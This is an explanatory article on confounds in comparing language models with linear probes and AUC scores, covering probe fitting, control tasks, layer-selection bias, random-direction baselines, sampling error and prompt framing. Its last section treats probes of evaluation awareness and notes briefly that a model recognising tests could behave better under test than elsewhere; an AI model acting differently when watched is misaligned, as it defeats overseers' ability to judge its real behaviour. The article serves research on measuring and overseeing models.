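# Confounds in probe-based comparisons of what language models know

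## What do a probe and its AUC score measure?

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations and predicts a label, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a prompt comes from a test. Researchers first used probes to find out what linguistic information, such as parts of speech, a neural network contains. They now also use them to compare models. If a probe on model A separates true from false statements with a score of 0.95 and a probe on model B scores 0.85, A may know more than B. But the gap could also come from a confound, which is anything other than knowledge that could produce it, such as a prompt layout that happens to suit one model better.

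### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this in a stack of layers, each of which computes one vector per token. This vector, typically a list of a thousand to several thousand numbers, is called the token's hidden state (or activation) at that layer. Each layer adds a contribution to the vector from the layer below, and the running total is called the residual stream. Layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the full stop that ends a sentence can hold information about the whole sentence.

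The last step of the computation is simple enough to write down. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give it in this form:

P(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Z(x)

Here f(x) is the final hidden state for the text x, g(y) is a vector that the model stores for the token y, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The dot product f(x) · g(y) multiplies the two vectors' entries pairwise and adds the results. It is the token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability.

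### Building a probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a method that most later work on truth probes broadly shares. They began with statements labelled true or false, such as those of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They kept the statements simple and uncontroversial because they wanted to study how models represent truth, not how many facts the models had learned.

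They then ran the model on each statement and recorded one hidden state. For LLaMA-2-13B, they used the layer 15 state over the closing punctuation mark. They chose this location by giving the model a false statement, swapping in hidden states from a true version one at a time, and checking which swaps shifted its output from FALSE towards TRUE. The token position matters because when they used the state over the last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes followed the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

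Next comes the fitting. A logistic-regression probe computes

p = σ( w · h + b ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the hidden state, w is a direction in the space of hidden states and b is a constant. The fitting procedure picks w and b so that p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, usually with a penalty on large w to discourage memorising. A simpler probe needs no optimisation at all: average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and take the difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. The two directions can disagree. If some other feature, such as topic, lies along a direction that overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its own direction to cancel the interference, which helps it sort the examples but moves it away from the direction along which truth itself varies.

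Finally, the researcher scores texts that were not in the probe's training data. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20%, or on different datasets. Details vary between studies. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a 70/30 split and a probe without the constant b. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe and reports that accuracy peaked in the middle layers and that the two standard linear classifiers did better than a small neural network.

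*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formally describes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the model and the model's training data. A difference between two scores can therefore be attributed to the models only if the probe and its dataset were the same. Belinkov also asks how to interpret a score such as 87.8. Judging whether it is high or low requires a baseline, so careful studies also report the same procedure's score on random labels (a control task) or on an untrained network.

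### The arithmetic of AUC

A probe gives each text a numerical score. The AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC) is the usual summary of how well these scores separate two classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1 (Paris is in France), 1.4 (Tokyo is in Japan) and 0.3 (Toronto is in Canada), and three false statements the scores 0.8 (Chicago is in Canada), −0.5 (Hanoi is in Poland) and −1.2 (Denver is in Vietnam). Pairing each true statement with each false one gives 3 × 3 = 9 pairs.

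| | Chicago, 0.8 | Hanoi, −0.5 | Denver, −1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris, 2.1 | right | right | right |
| Tokyo, 1.4 | right | right | right |
| Toronto, 0.3 | wrong | right | right |

The probe ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. (A tie would count as half.)

This calculation used only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order, such as adding a constant, doubling every score or passing the scores through σ, leaves the AUC at 0.89. Accuracy also depends on a threshold. If statements that score above 0 are classified as true, the imaginary probe gets five of six right, with Chicago as the one mistake. Adding 3 to every score puts all six above 0, so all six are classified as true and accuracy drops to 50%, while the AUC stays the same. AUC therefore measures how well the scores rank the examples, regardless of where the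 threshold is set.

An AUC well below 0.5 is also informative. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a direction inside language models with an AUC close to one on affirmative statements and close to zero on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in France"). An AUC near zero means the direction separates the two classes almost perfectly but in reverse order. Averaging the two AUCs would give a value near 0.5, which could make the direction look uninformative.

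*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) also defines knowledge by ranking pairs of answers. A model's knowledge of a single question is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score, and the paper averages this fraction over questions. The paper relates this measure to AUC, but an ordinary AUC over a pooled dataset also compares a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to another, so just separating easy questions from hard ones can raise this AUC.

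### The model's own score: margin and calibration

The model's outputs supply a score too. Ask whether a statement is true and compare the probabilities of YES and NO as the next token. In the formula for P(y | x), the normalising number Z(x) cancels:

log P(YES | x) − log P(NO | x) = f(x) · ( g(YES) − g(NO) )

This quantity is the margin. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES when the margin is positive and NO when it is negative. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out that the margin is itself a fixed linear readout of the final hidden state. The model's weights set the direction of this readout, while an experimenter uses labels to find a linear probe's direction and can do so at any layer.

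The margin is a score, so it has an AUC. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) computes P(True), a common output-based measure, as p_A / (p_A + p_B), where A and B are answer letters that stand for "correct" and "incorrect". This equals σ(log p_A − log p_B), which is an increasing function of the margin between the two letters, so P(True) has the same AUC as that margin.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are right, and it depends partly on putting the decision threshold in the right place. Villuri and colleagues tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by one change of meaning, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, but the AUC of its margin was 0.887 because the valid conclusions mostly had higher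 margins than the invalid ones. A probe on the model's hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. The model's margins were shifted relative to the threshold, as the scores were in the worked example when we added 3 to each. The size of such a shift is the threshold offset.

### Decodable, expressed, used

A study that reports "the model knows X" may be making any of three claims. The information may be decodable, meaning a probe can predict the label from hidden states it has not seen before. It may be expressed, meaning one can predict the label from the model's answers. Or the model may use the information to compute those answers. Villuri and colleagues use "knows" for the first claim and "expresses" for the second, and they estimate both with AUC. That convention is workable, but decodability is not the same as having a fact stored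 or being able to work it out. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the hidden states encode which word is present, and the word reveals its category. Conversely, a low probe score may mean only that a linear probe was too weak for the form in which the model holds the information.

How far decodable and expressed information can come apart is a question with some mathematics behind it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, write R for the final hidden state, S for the logits of the candidate answers, Ẑ for the answer with the highest logit and Z for the correct one. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and no step can add information about Z. Hence

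H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

where H stands for the uncertainty about Z that remains once one has seen the quantity after the bar. The hidden state is always at least as informative as the answer, so some gap between a probe and behaviour is to be expected. It takes more to show that the information got lost on the way to the logits. Their counterexample is tiny. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let R equal Z, and let the two logits be 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model picks class 0 every time. On every error a probe of R gives the right answer. But anyone who reads the second logit can recover Z just as well, so nothing had gone missing before the model chose the larger number.

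They then tried the comparison on a real model, the last checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, which is small and public. The prompt paired several names with tasks, added some distracting text, and asked for the task that belonged to one name. They fitted one decoder to the final hidden state and another to the candidate logits, and tested both on the 193 trials that the model got wrong. The two decoders performed almost equally well, with a difference in log loss of −0.007 (interval −0.179 to 0.162). The training sets had only 20 examples per class, so they could have missed a modest advantage for the hidden state.

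Gekhman and colleagues found a larger gap on factual questions. Across three models, a linear probe on hidden states ranked answers better than any output-based score they tried, by a relative 40% on average. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but they tested three: the probability of the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True). The outputs could therefore in principle contain some of the information behind the 40% gap in a form these scores miss. Judging by the logic and factual tasks, the share of "unexpressed" information that is already in the logits seems to vary a good deal with the task.

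A higher AUC does not show that a model uses what a probe finds. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how activations can encode a property that the later computation ignores. Testing whether the model uses the property requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on its output. Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards TRUE, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as confident as for a true statement). The test statements were translations from Spanish, which logistic-regression and mass-mean probes classified about equally well. With probes trained on the city statements, the two directions had very different effects in LLaMA-2-13B, where logistic regression scored 0.13 and mass-mean scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were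 close, at 0.55 and 0.58 respectively.

Researchers can also remove a direction instead of adding it. Amnesic probing replaces each hidden state h with h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w, which deletes the component along the probe's direction w, and then checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Unchanged behaviour does not prove that the model wasn't using the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Successful steering along a direction also does not prove that the unmodified model uses that direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected 67% of Pythia-1.4B's errors on their set of failures by steering towards the answer that the probe had decoded, compared with about 8% using a wrong direction of equal size, but they decline to conclude that the unmodified model relies on the direction.

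### Four ways to compare models

The most common way to compare models is to fit a new probe to each one, using the same texts and labels. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) did this for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For every layer of every model, the study took the difference between the mean hidden state on prompts that looked like tests and the mean on prompts that looked like ordinary use. It scored these directions on a second dataset of 400 prompts, kept the best layer for each model, and reported how far the AUC lay from 0.5. The distance grew with model size. However, this measure treats an AUC of 0.2 the same as an AUC of 0.8, although 0.2 means that the direction learned on one dataset tended to rank examples from the other in reverse. A gap between models shows a difference in knowledge only if they were tested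 with the same texts, labels, surrounding wording, token position, number of training examples, type of probe and rule for picking a layer. Surface cues must not predict the label either, since one model may simply encode the cue more cleanly. Sometimes it is better to leave models out, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does with instruction-tuned models, on the grounds that tuning alters next-token probabilities in ways that would confound the analysis.

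Another design trains the probe to predict whether each model's own answers are right, using labels that come from grading those answers. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that choosing among a model's candidate answers with such a probe raised accuracy on every task examined, by 30 to 40 points in some categories of error. This is an impressive result for finding errors, but the design is awkward for comparing models, because two models that answer differently get different labels on the same questions. If model A fails only on chemistry and model B fails occasionally in every subject, a probe that only recognises chemistry will score very well on A and poorly on B. For a fair comparison, the questions and the grading must be the same, and the right and wrong answers must have a similar mix of topics and difficulty in both models. Even then, the AUC measures how detectable a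 model's mistakes are, so a model that makes very few mistakes can still score low.

Instead of refitting a probe, a researcher can transfer it by training it on one model and applying it unchanged to another. This assumes that the two models use the same coordinates, but even identical outputs don't guarantee this. Replacing f(x) with M f(x) and g(y) with (M⁻¹)ᵀ g(y) in the formula for P(y | x), where M is any invertible matrix, leaves every dot product and therefore every next-token probability unchanged. But a probe with direction w now computes w · M f(x) instead of w · f(x). If M is a quarter turn that moves truth from the first coordinate to the second and puts something unrelated in the first, the transferred probe falls to chance, while a refitted probe scores the same as before. Marconato and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map always connects the final hidden states of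 two models that produce the same probabilities, if those states have the same number of dimensions and the models' vectors fill the available space.

A drop in a probe's score under transfer indicates a loss of knowledge only if the hidden-state coordinates have stayed aligned. The usual check is to refit the probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha used both frozen and refitted probes to follow a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting removed about half of the apparent loss. If two models' hidden states differ in length, a probe can transfer between them only through a fitted map from one space to the other, and the quality of that map could also explain the result.

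The remaining design measures how far the probe's AUC exceeds that of the model's behaviour, then compares this gap across models. Villuri and colleagues did this for several sizes of the Qwen3 family. From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC rose from 0.964 to 0.989 and the margin's rose much more, from 0.887 to 0.980, so the gap shrank from about 0.08 to less than 0.01. The gap depends even more on how behaviour is measured. Scoring the smallest model by the words it produced, which were always YES, gives an AUC of 0.5 and a gap of 0.46, almost six times as large, with the same probe.

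Gekhman and colleagues report a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. To conclude from this how much knowledge each model fails to express, one would want the same questions, candidate answers, form of response and metric on both sides of the gap. In their study, each model generated its own candidates, and filtering left slightly different question sets. The gap is also a percentage of the output-based score, so the same absolute difference gives a larger percentage for a model whose outputs rank answers poorly. And the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores had no training set. Ravulapalli and Chadha remove this last difference by fitting a decoder to the candidate logits, using the same labelled trials as for the decoder on the hidden state.

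## How much of a score comes from the probe, the choice of layer and chance?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its score can come from the labels rather than the model. The score also depends on how many layers the researcher searched and which examples ended up in the test set. Any of these can make two models that know the same things score differently.

### Tasks that the probe learns by itself

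Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. A probe can succeed at this just by recognising the word, acting as a lookup table filled in from the labelled examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise words' tags. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the usual 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

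The hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. These scores are for sentences outside the training data, but memorisation can still raise them because the same words appear again. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it slightly lowered the 1,000-unit network's selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1 points.

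The control task also changed how the layers compared. The table gives the linear probe's results in per cent, including those for an untrained network applied to ELMo's word vectors.

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is 0.6 points ahead on accuracy, but layer 2 is 5.4 points ahead on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, so a probe there benefits more from it. The same confound can arise when comparing two models. Selectivity reveals the confound but doesn't correct for it, because a model could also gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise, so it is worth reporting each model's accuracy on the real task and the control task as well as the difference.

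*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, which is that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although another experiment there had suggested the opposite.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise a more radical objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that information theory doesn't distinguish between a probe learning a task from hidden states and the hidden states already encoding it, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can get. They also prove that if different sentences always produce different hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about a label as the sentence itself. In the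 limit, this makes comparing models pointless, because a powerful enough probe with enough labels could learn geography from the labels alone and score equally well on any two models that preserve the sentence "Paris is in France". Models can still differ in how easily a limited probe with limited labels can extract the answer, so the sizes of the probe and its training set are part of the result.

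Some recent work designs controls to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that position still helps predict the label but nothing else does. The real probes beat this control by an average AUC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a gap that position alone cannot explain.

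### How much effort the score takes

Two probes can reach similar accuracies even when one had to learn much more from the labels than the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) therefore replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels and use the predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted at 0.9 costs 0.15 bits and one predicted at 0.5 costs a whole bit. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger batches until the receiver has the full dataset. With K possible labels and batches ending at t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

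L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ( labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ ),

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A pattern that the probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code. Random tags give a long one, because knowing the tag of one word is no help with the next.

On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a neural-network probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the code length, the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Code length also varied less than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was more accurate on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.38%). The code lengths of the two layers differed clearly with both seeds.

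Untrained networks provide another baseline. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised every layer above them. In part-of-speech tagging, the first trained layer scored 97.8% and the randomised one 95.7%, but the code for the randomised network was 53% longer (294 kilobits against 192). Zhang and Bowman (2018) had found a similar contrast more simply in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. When they gave the probes fewer labelled examples, the untrained network scored far below the trained ones.

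Comparing models requires an untrained copy of each one, because width and architecture also affect what a probe can read from random weights. A high probe score on the untrained copy suggests that the wording alone predicts the label. A low score is less conclusive, because a model that has learned to encode a surface cue that predicts the label will also beat its untrained copy and get a short code length in minimum description length probing.

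### Width and memorisation

A linear probe can also memorise individual examples if the hidden states are long enough. With n training examples and d entries in each hidden state, the probe sorts the examples perfectly if w · hᵢ + b equals +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. That gives n equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments, a solution exists for every labelling when d is at least n − 1. For 1,000 examples, that means at least 999 dimensions. A model of width 3,584 meets this condition, but a model of width 896 does not, so there are labellings that its probe cannot fit.

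However, those labellings are rare. By Cover's counting theorem, the share of all labellings that a linear probe can separate is

2^(1−n) × Σ C(n − 1, k), summing k from 0 to d,

where C counts combinations. This share stays close to 1 until n gets near 2(d + 1), which is 1,794 for a width of 896. At 1,000 examples, both models would almost certainly fit random labels perfectly. At 2,000, the wider model still always fits them and the narrower one almost never does. A comparison of training-set scores could then favour the wider model whatever the labels meant.

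Scoring on held-out examples repairs this. If the labels are random, memorising them is no help with new examples, and the expected AUC is 0.5 at any width. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show how large the illusion is without this precaution. They study probes for demographic bias and describe two classes by their separation s, the distance between the class centres relative to the spread within each class. If both classes have normal distributions with the same spread, the best possible AUC is

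AUC = Φ( s / √2 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 300 examples, a width of 768 and a true separation of zero, a naive estimate of s came out at 3.24, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.99. Estimating the quantities on separate halves of the data brought s down to 0.50. That still corresponds to 0.64, so a small sample can leave some apparent separation even after the split.

Regularisation, such as the penalty on large w, often improves the held-out score, but the same penalty setting can constrain two models' probes by different amounts. If model B's hidden states are twice as large as model A's, a w half as long produces the same scores, and a penalty on the squared length of w is only a quarter as large. Putting the features on a common scale removes this difference, but a wider hidden state still gives the probe more irrelevant directions to fit when labels are scarce.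 Repeating the comparison with several training-set sizes would show whether the gap between the two models closes as labels are added.

### The best of many layers

Many studies fit a probe at every layer and report the best score. Suppose that none of the layers contains anything useful. The AUC at each layer then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√( (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋) ),

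where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 100 of each, this is 0.041. The best of 24 independent layers would on average score about 0.58 and the best of 80 about 0.60, so the deeper model gains 0.02 just from having more attempts. In practice neighbouring layers are very similar because each one adds to the vector from the layer below. The size of the bias depends on how many layers behave differently, which may be far fewer than the model has.

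The study of evaluation awareness in 15 models, described above, kept the best layer for each model. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which uses probes to distinguish a model's successful attempts at problems from its failures, also reports the highest AUC across layers and acknowledges that it had no separate holdout for choosing the layer. It is safer to choose the layer on separate data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used 40% of its data to find a direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set a threshold and the last 20% for the test.

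Sadhu and colleagues also gave random directions the same choice of layers to find the null score, which is what the procedure yields when the direction carries no information. On texts about whether conduct complied with a regulation, the null score was 0.71, compared with 0.95 for their probe. On true/false statements and film reviews it ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, and without layer selection it was 0.49 to 0.51. The effect persisted with more data, and the null score was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs of film reviews. They conclude that each study has to measure the null score for its own search and cannot use one from another study.

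### When arbitrary directions score 0.9

More data may not help, because the separation a random direction finds between two classes can be real. If one coordinate of the hidden state varied far more than the others and happened to differ between the classes, almost any random direction would pick up some of it, with a positive or negative sign, and so rank the examples well or in reverse. The AUC would average 0.5 over many directions, but individual directions would score around 0.9 or 0.1.

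Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found a similar spread. A context-memory conflict occurs when a text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct biographies with one altered year and asked it to break them into short claims, correcting any errors. The model restored the original year in 108 of the claims and copied the altered one in 62. Yen then tested whether a probe trained to detect a more familiar kind of conflict could tell these apart. Yen trained a probe at each layer on 852 hidden states from NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset that replaces the answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type, and applied each probe unchanged to the claims.

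The AUC reached 0.98 at layer 28, the last layer. A test that shuffled the labels 2,000 times and accounted for the search over 21 layers gave the smallest possible p-value, 0.0005. Yen then scored the claims with 1,000 random directions. At layer 28, the middle 95% of them had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91, whereas the formula above, with 108 and 62 claims, gives a range of about 0.41 to 0.59 for a useless score. At layer 19, the probe's AUC of 0.91 was within the range for random directions, which extended to 0.92, even though 0.91 is excellent by the usual standard.

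Shuffling the labels tests whether the two classes differ along the probe's direction. Comparing with random directions tests whether the probe's direction separates them better than a random one. The probe must pass the second test to support Yen's hypothesis that both kinds of conflict share a mechanism. After correction for the 21 layers, it passed only at layer 28, with an adjusted p of 0.02. At that layer, it also passed when the random directions followed the variation in the NQ-Swap hidden states (0.01) but failed when they followed the variation in the claims (0.15). Probes that Yen trained directly on the claims scored 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer, so the two groups were very easy to separate, and it is not surprising that random directions often separated them too.

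This result comes from one small contrast in one model. The random-direction test is also strict, because a probe can fail it while detecting a genuine signal that many other directions also pick up. The scores of random directions do not always vary so widely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that they stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models.

An earlier run on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters had suggested that the probe transfers only above a minimum model size. That run tested a single layer, and Yen withdrew the claim after seeing how much the score depended on the layer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28.

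A random split between training and test data also distorted Yen's first held-out scores. NQ-Swap stores each question in two versions, one with a conflict and one without. The split often put one version in the training set and the other, nearly identical but with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far below chance, and rose to 56% when Yen kept both versions of each question in the same set.

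### The error of a difference between two scores

Even with the layer fixed in advance, an AUC from a limited number of examples is only an estimate. The usual formula for its standard error, due to Hanley and McNeil, is

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₊ n₋),

where A is the AUC, Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random positive examples both score higher than one negative, and Q₂ the chance that one positive scores higher than two negatives. These terms are needed because each example takes part in many pairs, so 100 positives and 100 negatives make 10,000 pairs but far fewer than 10,000 independent observations.

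For A = 0.85 and 100 examples of each class, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and the standard error is 0.028. If researchers test two models that both score 0.85 on separate sets of this size, the squared standard errors add, so the difference has a standard error of 0.039. The 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.076, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.01 would take about 1,500 examples of each class in each set.

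Testing both models on the same examples usually makes the comparison more precise, because examples that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference drops from 0.039 to 0.025. A paired bootstrap accounts for this correlation without having to estimate it. The researcher draws examples at random from the test set, with replacement, computes both models' AUCs on that sample and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Computing a separate interval for each model would lose the precision gained from using the same examples.

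If a test set contains 20 facts in ten wordings each, its 200 sentences may be worth little more than 20 independent examples. The bootstrap therefore has to be clustered, drawing whole groups (here, each fact with all its wordings) rather than single sentences. Clustering makes little difference if the groups are small. In one of Yen's comparisons, the 67 positive claims came from 63 people, and the interval was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering and 0.863 to 0.940 without.

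Neither bootstrap includes the variation from training the probe if the probe stays fixed while the test examples change. Yen refitted the probes on 20 different splits of the training data, and the standard deviation of the AUC at a given layer ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. The upper end of that range is larger than the sampling errors in the example above. A fuller interval would come from repeating the training and the choice of layer in every draw, for both models.

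Averaging over several random seeds helps but adds no new data. An early version of Hai and Li's detection test ran cross-validation five times on one sample and treated the five results as independent. Its false positive rate on pure noise was 22% to 37%, instead of the intended 5%. Hai and Li found that cross-validation itself also widened the spread of null scores by 20% to 31%, and they now allow for 40%.

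Near an AUC of 1, a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in separation. Under the formula AUC = Φ(s / √2), raising the separation s from 1 to 2 lifts the AUC from 0.76 to 0.92, but raising it from 4 to 8 lifts the AUC only from 0.998 to just under 1. Hai and Li tested bias probes on sentences with explicit demographic markers and found separations of roughly 8 to 40, with AUCs close to 1 throughout. They conclude that such scores cannot be used to rank models. The bootstrap also fails when a probe separates the test set perfectly, because every resample gives an AUC of 1 and the interval has no width. Sadhu and colleagues report a one-sided bound in such cases instead of a perfect score.

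Compression can also distort a trend. In the Qwen3 results of Villuri and colleagues, the AUC gap between probe and margin shrank by 88% from the smallest model to the largest. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the corresponding gap in separation would have shrunk by only 60%, from 0.83 to 0.33.

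## Can the wording of the prompt decide which model scores higher?

Yes, it can, at least for probes of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers care about this ability because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is not factual knowledge, but it is where researchers have most thoroughly measured how wording affects model comparisons.

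### Two studies with different trends

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, the study of 15 models described above, reports that probe scores follow a power law, with each doubling of model size multiplying the score by about the same factor. The models came from four families: Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. Qwen 2.5's scores did not rise with size, and the main analysis excludes them on the grounds that Qwen models may have seen some benchmarks during training.

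*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same kind of probe and the same 400 test prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table gives each model's best AUC across layers, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | AUC, from smallest to largest model |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.711 (0.5B), 0.791 (1.5B), 0.792 (3B), 0.690 (7B), 0.754 (14B), 0.730 (32B) |
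| Gemma 2 | 0.756 (2B), 0.660 (9B), 0.586 (27B) |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.873 (1B), 0.694 (3B) |

Gemma 2's scores fall steadily, Qwen 2.5's go up and down, and a model with one billion parameters has the highest score. When Manek asked that model directly whether each prompt came from a test, only 60% of its replies were readable, and about half of those were right. Manek also found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, they produced endings that were little like the real ones.

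The two studies share only the Gemma and Llama families, in different generations, so differences between the models could explain the disagreement. The chat template, the markup that separates a user's words from the model's, could also explain it. In an appendix to the 15-model study, GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default template than with two others on the same questions.

### Thirty-six framings of the same task

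Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied only the framing. Noël wrote six texts telling the model that it was in a test and six telling it that it was in ordinary use, then paired them in all 36 combinations. Both texts in a pair surrounded the same tasks. For each pair, Noël used the difference between the mean hidden states under the two texts as a probe. Noël scored each probe as in the earlier studies, by the AUC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer on the same 400 test prompts.

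The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models. In the following three cases, only the deployment text changed. The evaluation text always told the model that supervisors were watching a monitored trial.

| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
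| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the first deployment text would report that awareness grows with size, but with the third, the smallest model scores well above the rest. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between size and awareness ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. The smallest model scored highest under 11 pairs and the largest under 14.

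Correlations over four points are often large by chance, so Noël split the test prompts into random halves and computed each framing pair's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for each half having fewer prompts than the full set. The trends therefore depend little on which prompts were in the test set, but they could still depend on the four models, which were the same for both halves.

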